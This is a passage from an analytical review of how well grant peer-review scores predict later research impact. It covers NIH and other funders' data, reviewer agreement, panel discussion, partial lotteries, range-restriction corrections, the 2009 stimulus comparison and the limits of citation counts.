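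Li and Agha also accounted for award size, and their estimate did not change. They estimated from the data how many extra citations come with extra money, whereas dividing by dollars assumes that doubling a budget should double the citations. If large grants yield less per dollar, as many activities do when they grow, dividing penalizes better-scored grants for being large. A funder with a fixed budget still has good reason to care about citations per dollar, because each large grant leaves less money for others. Danthi, Wu and colleagues (2015) reported in *Citation Impact of NHLBI R01 Grants* that when the 2009 economic stimulus let the heart institute fund some R01s past its usual line, those grants likewise showed no clear difference in citations per dollar from R01s funded within it.

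Money cannot be the whole explanation, though, because two of the three outcomes in the 2014 study of 1,492 grants were plain citation counts, and scores did not predict those either.

An analysis of 1,755 new R01 grants from the National Institute of Mental Health, funded between 2000 and 2009, also found no association between scores and productivity or citation impact, even after adjusting for subject, publication year, the length and size of the grant, and several facts about the investigator. The investigator's earlier funding and academic productivity were moderately strong predictors of citation impact. This suggests that at least some of the variation in impact that scores miss is predictable, although Fang and colleagues attribute part of the weak link between scores and impact to the "inherent unpredictability of scientific research".

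These samples are small compared with Li and Agha's, but probably large enough to detect a correlation of the size they found. If the true correlation were about 0.08, a sample of 1,492 grants would detect it almost nine times out of ten, so two samples are unlikely to have both missed it by chance. Scores may have predicted later citations less well in these fields, or funding lines may have tightened by the 2000s, so that funded scores fell within a narrower range, which makes any correlation harder to detect.

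Researchers disagree about what one of the earliest datasets shows. Fang and colleagues write that an analysis of more than 400 renewal applications at the NIH's general medical sciences institute found no correlation between scores and publications. Stephen Gallo and colleagues, in a paper about another funder, write that work from the same institute showed a modest but statistically significant correlation. The link is weak enough that it could be described either way.

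### Evidence from other funders

*The Validation of Peer Review through Research Impact Measures* (Gallo, Carpenter and colleagues, 2014) contains the most favorable result outside the NIH. It used data from the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS), which runs peer review for other funders. Between 1999 and 2006, AIBS reviewers scored 2,063 mostly biomedical proposals from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 for a funder that Gallo and colleagues can't name because of a confidentiality contract. The funder supported 227 of them. Gallo and colleagues counted citations to the papers listed in each project's final report and adjusted them for age, using the average for molecular biology.

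Gallo and colleagues reported a moderate correlation, with an R squared of 0.44. This is not comparable to Fang and colleagues' 0.0078, because Gallo and colleagues grouped the grants that had the same score, averaged the citations within each group, and fitted a line through the 21 averages. Averaging removes most of the variation between grants that makes individual outcomes hard to predict. An R squared of 0.44 therefore means that scores predict the average citations of a group fairly well.

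Another of their tests used individual grants. Projects with scores of 1.7 or better had statistically significantly more citations than those with scores of 1.8 or worse (t = 2.66, p = 0.008). Given the sample size, the split accounts for about 3% of the variation. This is higher than the NIH figure, but with so few grants the true share could be anywhere from well under 1% to almost 10%, so the link could be as weak as the NIH's.

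Gallo and colleagues removed one extreme grant with a very good score of 1.3 and far more citations than any other. Including it would have made the trend look stronger, so removing it did not favor peer review. Their pooling of eight years of awards is a bigger concern. Applications rose from 91 in 1999 to 550 in 2006, while the average score and the adjusted citations per grant both improved. Part of the link between scores and citations may therefore come from differences between early and late rounds, but a funder needs to tell apart proposals in the same round. Gallo and colleagues think application quality really improved, because the funder had a larger pool to choose from.

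They suggest several reasons their results look better than those of the NIH institutes. The funder assembled new panels to match each year's proposals, whereas the NIH mostly uses standing ones. It also had no system for resubmission. At the NIH, applicants can revise a rejected proposal in response to the reviewers' critiques, and the improved score may reflect how well they followed advice more than how good the idea was. Finally, the funder supported proposals further down the list, so the funded group covered a wider range of scores.

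The last reason may be the most important, since a relationship is easier to see across a wide range than a narrow one. Lindner and Nakamura (2015) go further in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, arguing that correlations among funded grants cannot be a valid test of peer review.

Citations were also concentrated in Gallo and colleagues' sample, where 30% of the funded grants produced 89% of the citation impact. Larger awards did not produce more citations, but years with more awards did. Gallo and colleagues infer that a funder might gain more by making more, smaller grants, which raises its chances of funding one of the rare big successes, although they note that some fields are inherently expensive. This strategy is appealing if panels can barely order good proposals, because it depends less on the order.

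According to Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Guthrie and colleagues (2018) systematically reviewed 105 studies and concluded that grant peer review is at best a weak predictor of later performance. Wang adds newer evidence from the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large computer-science conference where the research is done whether or not the paper is accepted. Reviewers' scores are public for both accepted and rejected papers. Wang examined 10,625 papers rejected between 2017 and 2024 to see which would have been the best to add to the program.

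The rejected conference papers with the highest average scores had better citation results over two years than the same number of rejected papers chosen at random, whether few or many were chosen. Reviewers' scores therefore carried some information about papers that had missed the cut. The conference reviewers had an easier task than an NIH panel, because they were reading finished papers, while grant reviewers judge work that mostly hasn't been done yet.

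## How far reviewers agree with one another

One reason scores predict citations so weakly may be their low reliability: other reviewers would often have scored the same proposals differently.

### Why disagreement limits prediction

Suppose a funder could ask every qualified reviewer to score a proposal and took the average. The correlation between this ideal average and later impact is the true validity of the scores. A real panel has only a few reviewers, so its average also contains luck, and the correlation that researchers observe is smaller:

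observed correlation = true validity × √(reliability of the score)

The Spearman-Brown formula shows how reliability rises as a funder adds reviewers. If single reviewers' scores correlate at ρ, the average of k reviewers' scores has a reliability of kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ). With ρ = 0.2 and three reviewers, the reliability is 0.6 / 1.4 = 0.43. The observed validity is the true validity multiplied by the square root of the reliability, here 0.65, so a true validity of 0.6 would appear as about 0.39.

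| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability of their average | Observed correlation if the true validity is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 12 | 0.75 | 0.52 |

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 89,284 reviews of 24,690 applications to four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Applications received 3.5 to 4.7 reviews on average, and the reliability of the average score was between 0.50 and 0.65. Researchers conventionally call 0.75 good, and these funders would need roughly 8 to 14 independent reviewers per application to reach it. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.24 between outside reviewers of 2,267 UK applications from 2023.

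Disagreement among reviewers explains only part of the weak link between NIH scores and citations. Among funded R01s, the correlation was about 0.09 in size. If NIH scores have a reliability of 0.43, perfectly reliable scores would have a correlation of 0.09 / √0.43, or 0.14, which is still weak. The correction could be larger, because reliability falls when proposals are similar. Suppose the standard deviation of quality among strong proposals is half that of the whole pool, while reviewers disagree about each proposal as much as before. The reliability of three reviewers then drops from 0.43 to 0.16, and the corrected correlation rises to 0.23.

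Reviewers can therefore give nearly identical scores and still be unreliable. At Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, a reviewer's score differed from the application's average by only 0.54 points on a seven-point scale, the smallest gap of the four. Dam also had the lowest reliability, 0.18, because its applications all got similar scores. The same may be true of the best-known counterexample, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015), which reported very high agreement among reviewers of these European Union grants but also measured how far scores lay from the average. Reviewers who give nearly every proposal a high mark will do well on that measure even if they rank the proposals very differently.

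### How often other reviewers would choose differently

Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) had a second set of reviewers score proposals that the US National Science Foundation had already reviewed by mail. The sample had 25 funded and 25 unfunded proposals from each of three fields: chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. Each set averaged close to four reviewers per proposal. The new scores would have changed the funding decision for 25% of the proposals. Cole and colleagues concluded that a proposal's fate depends about half on the proposal and the applicant, and about half on the luck of who reviews it.

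The psychologist Stevan Harnad objected that the word "reversals" made an ordinary result sound dramatic. The two sets of average scores correlated at between 0.60 and 0.66, and counting the reversals added no further information. A quick calculation supports him. With that correlation, if both sets of averages follow bell curves, about 27% to 30% of proposals should land in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. The Spearman-Brown formula, applied in reverse, gives a correlation between single reviewers of roughly 0.3, close to the highest figure among the Norwegian funders.

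Harnad also pointed out that the foundation's staff relied on reviewers' comments as well as their scores, and never had to fund exactly half of a set of 50 proposals. But the second point counts against him if the success rate is below half. With a correlation of 0.62 and money for only the top fifth, a second set of reviewers would reject about half of the winners.

Wang describes two later studies that estimated the role of luck from the scores of a single round of review. Mayo and colleagues (2006) asked what would have happened if a different pair of reviewers had read each proposal. Depending on the pair, the top-ranked proposal would have missed the cutoff between 9% and 35% of the time. Graves and colleagues (2011) studied 2,705 Australian applications, of which 620 won funding. They used a bootstrap, redrawing the reviewers' scores at random many times and working out who would have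 won each time. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% lost in at least one draw. Of all the applications, 9% won in every draw.

Only about 250 of the 620 winners would have been funded whoever reviewed them. The other 59% includes both grants that would have lost half the time and grants that would rarely have lost, so luck did not necessarily decide all of them.

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH's review process and had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications. The reviewers did not agree about quality in either their scores or their written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposed research. According to Jerrim (2020), Pier and colleagues wrote that review is "completely random" for grants above a certain quality threshold.

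The study of 25 applications is weak evidence that review scores are pure noise. All 25 projects eventually won NIH funding, although some had failed at the first attempt, so the reviewers were comparing proposals that were already good. Even competent reviewers will show little agreement in such a group, and 25 applications are too few to distinguish a little agreement from none. Among the 102,740 best-scored R01s, better scores went with somewhat more citations, which would not happen if the scores were pure noise.

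Reviewers seem to agree more about which proposals to reject than about which to fund. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a weak application deserved funding 81% to 82% of the time, but only 33% to 35% of the time for the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap comes from how agreement was measured. If two reviewers scored at random and each thought one application in ten good enough to fund, they would still both reject 81% of them. The reviewers' scores also differed by more points on the weak applications than on the strong ones. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it looks for the common view that panels are good at rejecting weak proposals and bad at identifying the best ones.

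### Whether discussion helps

Funders convene panels partly because they hope discussion will correct individual reviewers' mistakes, and panel members usually agree more after meeting. But applicants also have reason to care whether another panel would have reached a similar view, and researchers can test that only by giving the same proposals to more than one panel.

Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels, and both panels assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. After discussion, the two panels agreed no better than if each had averaged the scores its members gave before the meeting.

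Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, found even less agreement. They recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them into four panels, and filmed the panels reviewing cancer research applications from a pool of 25, with names and other identifying details altered. The panels followed the NIH's usual procedure, including triage. Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and negative for less than that.

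| Scores | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before the meeting | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel's final vote | 0.665 | −0.052 |

Discussion brought scores closer together within each panel but not between panels. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the assigned reviewers' average scores in different panels grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale. With so few applications, this increase is on the edge of statistical significance (p = 0.051), so it is safer to conclude only that discussion failed to bring the panels together.

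The films suggest how panels come to score differently. Members often commented on each other's scores, and in doing so each panel worked out its own idea of what a 3 or a 4 means. One application, which the researchers called Molloy, went to three panels. In two of them, the assigned reviewers started with the same average, 3.0. In the first, all three reviewers had settled on 4 when the chair remarked that this was a very good score given how serious the concerns were, and all three immediately changed to 5. In the second, the reviewers' average stayed at 3.0. The first panel gave the application an overall score of 50 and the second gave it 30. The third panel never discussed it.

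High agreement after a meeting is therefore poor evidence that a panel judged the applications accurately. Hesselberg and colleagues note that people in a group may defer to authority or anchor on the first number they hear, which narrows the spread of scores without adding information. In the UK data, panelists agreed with one another more than outside reviewers did (0.38 against 0.24), possibly because they had already read the outside reviews and anchored on them.

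Panel discussion changes few funding decisions. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10% to 13% of proposals across the funding line. Discussion may still catch a factual error or a fatal flaw that one reviewer missed, but agreement figures alone can't show whether the right proposals were moved.

### Error or legitimate disagreement

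Some scholars don't see disagreement among reviewers as a defect. Harnad thought that some "creative disagreement" is essential to science. Stephen Cole, replying to later critics of peer review in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, argued that low reliability reflects how little scientists agree about work at the research frontier, rather than reviewer bias. On this view, a panel that always agreed would be worse, because its members would share the same blind spots.

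The formula for observed correlation assumes a fixed true validity. The earlier argument partly reverses if we instead hold each reviewer's skill fixed, so that any one reviewer's score correlates with later impact at 0.15. The average of k such reviewers then correlates with impact at 0.15 × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between reviewers' scores. With three reviewers, that is 0.22 if ρ is 0.2, but only 0.18 if ρ is 0.6. For reviewers of equal skill, disagreement makes the average more predictive, because they notice different things and their mistakes partly cancel out. A funder who believes this should add reviewers and average their independent scores, and has less reason to make them talk until they agree.

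The Norwegian data partly fit this view. Few reviewers were consistently harsh or lenient, and adjusting every score for such habits would cut disagreement by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Reviewers chosen for their subject expertise disagreed about 15% more than others, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted they would disagree less. This may be because specialists know more about the open questions on which informed people differ, but they may also have been given more complicated applications.

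But some of the disagreement is plainly error. Pier and colleagues found in 2018 that reviewers did not agree on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. Two reviewers who list the same faults and then give a 2 and a 4 agree about the science but use the scale differently. Clearer instructions ought to help, but the evidence so far is thin. Guthrie and colleagues, in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, describe one study in which brief training raised reliability from 0.61 to 0.89. But Hesselberg and colleagues cite a Cochrane review (a systematic review of medical evidence) that found only ten controlled trials of reviewer training and no clear evidence that any method works.

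Nobody has measured how much of the disagreement among reviewers comes from error and how much from real differences of opinion. The distinction hardly matters to applicants, since either way a different set of reviewers might have recommended funding. It matters to funders because training can reduce error but should not remove real differences of opinion.

### Lotteries among proposals that pass review

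If reviewers cannot reliably rank good proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder draws the winners at random from the rest. Fang and Casadevall recommended this in 2016. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications* reports that Pier and her co-authors also recommended it after their 2018 experiment.

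The Health Research Council of New Zealand already uses a ballot after peer review in one of its schemes. Wang reports that applicants to the scheme favored randomization by about two to one in a survey by Liu and colleagues (2020). They had chosen to apply to a scheme with a ballot, so other researchers may be less keen. In a survey by Philipps (2022), scientists rejected a pure lottery but accepted one that followed peer review.

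Heyard and colleagues (2022) proposed a narrower lottery for the Swiss National Science Foundation. They analyzed proposal scores with a hierarchical model, which can separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers. The model ranks the proposals and estimates how uncertain each rank is. Near the funding line, the ranks were too uncertain to justify a sharp cutoff. The researchers would therefore fund proposals clearly above the line, reject those clearly below it, and draw lots for the rest.

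This design would lose few citations. By our earlier estimate, a lottery across the top 20% would reduce citations per grant by about 8% to 16%. Suppose instead that the lottery covers only the 8th to 12th percentiles and the funder can fund half of those proposals. Funding by rank would pick proposals that average the 9th percentile, and the lottery would pick ones that average the 10th. On Li and Agha's estimates, that one-point difference would reduce citations per grant by about 2% to 3%, and only for grants in that band.

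The case for a lottery is partly about fairness. Chance already affects applicants near the funding line, because their results depend on which reviewers they get, and any prejudice those reviewers share will count against the same people every time. A random draw gives everyone in the band the same chance. Avin (2019) also argued that randomization protects unconventional work, though it can only protect proposals that pass the first round.

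The first round is the weak point, because a lottery doesn't resolve disagreement over which proposals should enter the draw. In the 2017 experiment, panels agreed little about which applications were good enough to discuss (alpha = 0.200), so luck would still affect which ones entered. A lottery also saves little work, since applicants still write full proposals and reviewers still read them. A funder that cares mainly about choosing the best projects could spend its money on more reviewers, although it would probably need two or three times as many, judging by the Norwegian figures. A lottery also ignores small but real differences between proposals. Whether equal treatment justifies losing 2% or 3% of citations is a question of values, which reliability studies can't settle.

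As of October 2026, no published trial seems to have compared the later results of projects chosen by lottery with those chosen by rank. A funder could run one cheaply by splitting the applications near its funding line into two groups, then choosing by rank in one and by lottery in the other. The trial would need many grants, because a difference of 2% or 3% is tiny next to the variation in citations between grants.

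## What is known about proposals that were rejected

Most of the studies described so far followed only funded projects. Rejected proposals have at least preliminary scores, but usually no finished project with citations to count. Because studies of funded grants leave out part of the range of scores, they probably understate how well reviewers can sort a whole pool of applications. Comparing funded with rejected proposals restores that range but tends to overstate this ability, because the funding itself can increase the impact of the winners' research.

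### What a sample of funded grants leaves out

Lindner and Nakamura argued against judging reviewers by funded grants alone. They had a stake in the answer because they worked at the NIH's Center for Scientific Review, which runs most of the agency's panels. Of the 39,337 new R01 applications they examined from fiscal years 2007 and 2008, panels discussed 48% and institutes funded 17.4%.

| Percentile score | Share of applications that institutes funded |
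|---|---|
| 0.1–10 | 95–96% |
| 10.1–15 | 86% |
| 15.1–20 | 57% |
| 25.1–30 | about 1 in 6 |
| 30.1–35 | about 1 in 16 |
| 35.1–40 | about 1 in 32 |

Of the funded applications, 97% had scores at the 30th percentile or better. An analyst who studies only these grants is comparing very good proposals with good ones. This range restriction can hide a strong relationship. Lindner and Nakamura cite a test that the psychologist Robert Thorndike developed to choose trainee pilots. Across all applicants, test scores correlated at 0.64 with completing the training. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18. The test was useful largely because it identified people who would fail, and few of those people were in the top 13%.

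The funded grants with poor scores are also unusual. About 15% of awards went to applications that would not have been funded if institutes had strictly followed the scores. The share ranged from 3% at the aging institute to 42% at the small center for complementary medicine. When staff choose such exceptions for their promise, comparing funded grants understates how well poor scores predict low impact.

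Projects also change between review and award. Institutes approved smaller budgets and shorter durations than applicants had requested, and they made larger cuts to applications with worse scores, which also waited longer for their awards. Lindner and Nakamura infer that staff and applicants used the time to fix weaknesses the panel had found, for example by correcting a design or dropping an unnecessary experiment. The score is not updated after these changes, so an improved project may do better than its score predicts.

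They measured money and time but not the scientific content of the projects, so the idea that projects were repaired after review is a plausible guess. Cutting the budgets of badly scored projects should also reduce their output, which would make panels look more accurate than they are. Changes after review could therefore bias the results in either direction.

### Correcting for the narrow range of scores

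Statisticians have a standard correction for range restriction. It assumes that citations follow a straight line in the score, with slope b, and that they scatter around the line with the same standard deviation, e, at every score. If the scores have a standard deviation of s, the correlation is bs / √(b²s² + e²). A wider range of scores raises s but leaves b and e unchanged, so the correlation rises. Solving for e in the narrow sample, and putting the result into the same expression for the whole pool, gives:

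R = rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

Here r is the correlation in the narrow sample, U is the standard deviation of scores in the whole pool divided by the standard deviation in the narrow sample, and R is the estimated correlation in the whole pool.

In Fang and colleagues' sample of grants at the 20th percentile or better, r squared was 0.0078, so the magnitude of r is 0.088. Scores in that sample have a standard deviation of about 5.6 points. If panels ranked every application, percentile scores would spread evenly from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 100 / √12 = 28.9. The ratio of the two standard deviations, U, is 28.9 / 5.6 = 5.16, and the estimated correlation among all applicants, R, is 0.454 / 1.095 = 0.41. Scores would account for about 17% of the variation in citations among all applicants, compared with less than 1% among the best-scored grants.

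The estimate depends on three assumptions that do not hold for citations: that the relationship between scores and citations is a straight line, that citations scatter evenly around that line, and that funders select on the score alone.

Citations cannot fall in a straight line over the whole range of percentile scores. In Fang and colleagues' sample, they fell by 9.6 for each percentile point, and the average funded R01 had 291. At that rate, the predicted count reaches zero about 30 points worse than the average grant, near the 40th percentile, and is negative for most of the proposals that the NIH rejects. Using the logarithm of citations avoids negative predictions. The correlation of 0.084 from the log calculation in an earlier section gives R = 0.40, nearly the same answer.

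Using log citations still requires a guess about how citations vary with score below the funding line. If log citations fall half as steeply as scores worsen across the whole pool as they do among the best-scored grants, R is 0.21.

The assumption of even scatter fails because citation counts vary more where they are higher on average. Taking the logarithm of the counts mostly fixes this, but zero has no logarithm, and 17% of the grants with the best possible score had no citations.

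The assumption of **selection on the score alone** fails because staff make exceptions, which can make the line relating citations to scores look flatter than it is and the corrected correlation come out too low. Li and Agha's full sample of funded R01s has a wider range of scores and more exceptions. Applying the same formula to it, with r = 0.094 and a standard deviation of 10.17, gives R = 0.26, compared with 0.41 in the narrower sample. The two values would match if the assumptions held. The difference could come from the exceptions, or from citations falling less steeply at worse scores.

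The pilot test shows how inaccurate the formula can be, because the true correlation there is known. If the test scores followed a bell curve, the best 13% would have a standard deviation 0.43 times that of the whole group. Applying the formula to the observed correlation of 0.18 then gives 0.39, but the true value is 0.64. So 0.4 is a reasonable guess for NIH panels, but it could be wrong by 0.2 in either direction.

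For a director choosing between proposals at the 8th and 14th percentiles, the uncorrected correlation of about 0.09 is the relevant one, because the choice falls within the narrow range of scores. The higher, corrected correlation matters to a funder deciding whether to review proposals at all. If citations keep falling by about 2% per point over the whole range, as they do in Li and Agha's score-only model, the best-scored fifth would average about 1.9 times the citations of grants drawn at random from all applications. If they fall by 1% per point, the ratio is about 1.4. Both gains are much larger than the 8% to 16% that a funder gains by ranking proposals within the top fifth. Most of the benefit of review may therefore come from rejecting proposals, whose results are never observed.

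### Why comparing winners with losers flatters reviewers

Rejected applicants usually continue their research, and researchers can track their later papers. But in a simple comparison of funded and rejected applicants, any effect of the funding looks like accurate prediction by the reviewers.

Gallo and Glisson (2018), in *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, reviewed 48 studies that compared funders' scores or decisions with some external measure of quality. Both worked at AIBS, the source of the data in Gallo's 2014 study. Of the 34 studies that included unfunded applicants, 31 (91%) found at least some predictive validity. Of the 14 that covered only funded applicants, 10 (71%) did. Of the four that did not, two measured citations per dollar, one was Fang and colleagues' analysis of the best-scored grants, and one had a very small sample.

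Range restriction could produce the 20-point gap, but so could the effect of the funding itself. A count of positive studies also leaves out effect sizes, and Gallo and Glisson say that many of the effects were small. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (2024) gives a much less favorable picture. It cites six works that found no relationship between an application's rank and later citations or publications, and three that found a weak one. Those works deal with rankings, while most of the studies that Gallo and Glisson counted compare winners with losers.

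Seven of the 48 studies compared reviewers' judgments only with papers the applicants had published before the review, so the grant could not have affected those papers. But reviewers usually see an applicant's record, so these studies mainly show that panels favor people with good records, and they cannot show whether panels predict later impact.

Studies of later careers can instead overstate how well reviewers predict success. Among applicants for the NIH's career development awards, 56% of winners later won further NIH funding, compared with 43% of rejected applicants with similar scores. Because the scores were similar, the gap can't be evidence that reviewers foresaw who would succeed. The award itself probably helped the winners, or the rejected applicants gave up and applied less often. Gallo and Glisson acknowledge both possibilities, but seem to have counted such results towards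 the 91%.

Economists measure the effect of a grant by comparing applicants just above the funding line with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a jump in output at the line reflects the grant. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2007) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to all NIH applications from 1980 to 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships and standard research grants (R01s). Each kind of award led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20% for fellows and 7% for R01 winners.

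Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect is small because scientists who lose one grant find money elsewhere. If so, comparisons of R01 winners and losers exaggerate reviewers' skill less than they otherwise would, though comparisons of young researchers exaggerate it more. Jacob and Lefgren's estimate applies to applicants near the funding cutoff, and those far below it may find other money much harder to get. The estimate also tracks applicants rather than proposals, so a scientist's publications on other projects don't show what the rejected project would have achieved.

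A French study that Gallo and Glisson describe came closer to following the proposals themselves. Decullier and colleagues (2014) tracked 481 clinical research protocols submitted to the French health ministry. Projects that the ministry funded were much more likely to start. Once started, however, projects were about as likely to be completed and published whether or not the ministry had funded them. The ministry's reviewers may have been unable to tell which projects would succeed, or the rejected projects that started anyway may have been the best of the rejected group, since they had probably convinced a hospital or another funder.

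### What happened when the NIH funded below the line

In February 2009 the US Congress gave the NIH $10.4 billion of economic stimulus money to spend within two years. The agency spent $1.73 billion of it on proposals that panels had already reviewed but that had missed the funding line. Applicants had written these proposals without knowing that the money was coming, so the spending created a natural experiment for comparing proposals on either side of the line.

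NHLBI, the heart institute, announced that it would fund R01s from the 15.1 to the 25th percentile if they could make significant advances in two years. It extended the range to the 35th percentile for early-stage investigators. In the study mentioned earlier, Danthi and colleagues compared 165 new R01s that the institute funded only because of the stimulus with 458 funded the same year under its normal payline.

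| Heart institute R01s, fiscal year 2009 | Below the line (165) | Above the line (458) |
|---|---|---|
| Median funding | $1.03 million | $1.87 million |
| Median duration | 3.0 years | 4.9 years |
| Publications by May 2014 | 996 | 3,895 |
| Publications per grant | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| Median citation impact per $1 million | 2.15 | 2.03 |

Citation impact here means citations adjusted for each paper's subject, type and year. The difference in impact per dollar was not statistically significant (P = 0.61), and it was still not significant after Danthi and colleagues accounted for other differences between the groups.

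Wang points out that finding no clear difference does not show that the two groups were equal. The middle half of the below-line grants ranged from 0.73 to 4.68 on this measure. Assuming a lognormal distribution, that much scatter makes the data consistent with anything from about 17% less impact per dollar below the line to about 35% more. Dividing by dollars may also have made the below-line grants look better, because they were smaller.

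An NIH-wide comparison did find a gap. In *Project Selection in NIH*, Park, Lee and Kim (2014) compared 2,790 below-line stimulus projects with 9,866 regular projects from the same funding announcements. They measured a project's impact by the citations to its most cited paper. The stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations per project and 13.8% fewer per dollar, and the gap per dollar came mainly from R01s. Stimulus projects were also 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the sample's top 5%, but no more likely to publish nothing. The 13.8% gap is within the range consistent with the heart institute's data and close to the 15% that Li and Agha's estimates imply for a ten-point difference in score.

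When Park and colleagues accounted for team size, recent grant money, the institution's grant record and other visible facts, the gap almost disappeared. They suggest that the NIH may have little insight beyond such facts. That conclusion is too strong, because they measured team size by counting the different authors on each project's papers. Projects that produce more papers usually have more authors, so adjusting for team size removes part of the difference that reviewers might have foreseen.

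The researchers also had no review scores and could not compare projects just above the funding line with those just below it, so some of the regular projects may have been much better. Stimulus projects also started later in the year. When they compared only projects that began between May and September 2009, the gap in impact grew to between 14% and 19%.

Gowder describes a similar comparison of small-business grants. The 479 regular awards performed about as well as the 19 stimulus awards, or slightly better, but 19 awards are too few to show much.

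None of this evidence covers proposals far down the ranking. The heart institute stopped at the 25th percentile for most applicants, and its staff looked for projects that suited a two-year grant. Lindner and Nakamura say that a proper test would fund projects at random across the whole range of scores and run them without improvements. If citations fell by only 1% per percentile point, half the rate in Li and Agha's score-only model, proposals in the bottom half of the ranking would average about half the citations of those in the top fifth. A funder would have an 80% chance of detecting that difference with only about 70 grants in each group. At $1.7 million each, the 70 low-ranked grants would cost about $120 million, or 7% of what the NIH spent on previously reviewed proposals in the stimulus. A public agency might find it hard to defend paying for projects that its own experts had judged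 poor.

### What citations miss

These comparisons also depend on how one measures success. Lindner and Nakamura argue that citations alone are not a valid measure of scientific impact. Researchers tend to cite papers that help them persuade readers, and they cite strong positive results more often than equally relevant studies that found little. Some papers with more than 1,000 citations have turned out to be wrong or impossible to reproduce. Citation counts could therefore underrate a panel that rewards careful methods over exciting claims.

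Citations can understate or overstate how well reviewers judge scientific value. If citations are a noisy measure of that value, they understate reviewers' skill. For example, if citations correlate at 0.5 with scientific value, and scores predict citations only through that value, an observed correlation of 0.09 between scores and citations means a correlation of 0.18 between scores and scientific value. But if reviewers and later authors share a taste for fashionable topics or famous names, the correlation with citations will overstate reviewers' skill. The typical citation study that Gallo and Glisson reviewed stopped counting about five years after the decision, which is early for novel work that gains recognition slowly.

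Citation counts also don't measure how often projects produce no publications. Gallo and Glisson re-examined the 227 biomedical awards from Gallo's 2014 study and found that 33% had led to none. Awards with worse scores were more likely to produce no publications, but the trend was not statistically significant (R squared = 0.23, p = 0.07) until they removed one outlying score, which raised R squared to 0.58. Half of the awards without publications had good scores, of 1.9 or better on the five-point scale.

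New drugs are a more important outcome of medical research than papers. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, the economist Matt Clancy describes a study of the NIH grants from 1980 to 2007 that a 40% budget cut would have eliminated. Fourteen drugs approved this century have patents that directly acknowledge one of these grants, and more than half of the new drugs studied have patents that cite at least one paper the grants supported. These grants were presumably close to the funding line, so the result suggests that proposals reviewers rank as marginal can still be valuable. But a patent may cite many papers, and a citation doesn't show that the drug depended on the grant.

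Citations and expert judgment can also favor different people. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, ranked researchers in Ireland by how many papers they had among the most cited 10% in their fields. The median winner of an Irish or European research award, chosen by peer review, either had no such paper or had fewer than the median researcher in the ranking. This comparison puts the panels at a disadvantage because the ranking selects people for being highly cited. It still shows that a panel can pick people whom citation counts would overlook, but it doesn't show which method picks better scientists.

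Experts can rate projects after they finish, as an alternative to measuring impact by citations. Gallo and Glisson found only two studies that did this. Claveria and colleagues (2000) found that the original review scores of 2,744 projects supported by Spain's health research fund significantly predicted the later ratings. Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel (2015) found a moderate correlation between the two for 1,689 projects at the Austrian Science Fund.

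The Austrian result looks more favorable to peer review than most of the citation studies, but Gallo and Glisson doubt that the later ratings were independent of the earlier ones. Experts who share the original panel's tastes, or who know that the panel liked the proposal, may approve of the results for the same reasons. Mutz and colleagues also relied on imputation, which fills in missing data using patterns in the existing data. For rejected proposals, this means assuming that their results would have followed the patterns seen in funded ones, an assumption nobody can check.

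A funder could reduce the first problem by giving finished projects to new reviewers who do not know the original scores. Gallo and Glisson think the cost of this second review would probably rule it out as a regular practice. A single large study would cost much less and would still show whether panels are better at predicting what experts value than at predicting citations.

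## How reviewers treat novel and risky proposals

Peer review scores can predict citations across thousands of grants and still undervalue new and risky proposals. The most common complaint about grant peer review is that reviewers mark down such proposals. Several studies support part of this complaint, but they measure different things, and few can show whether the reviewers were wrong.

### Novelty, risk and ambition

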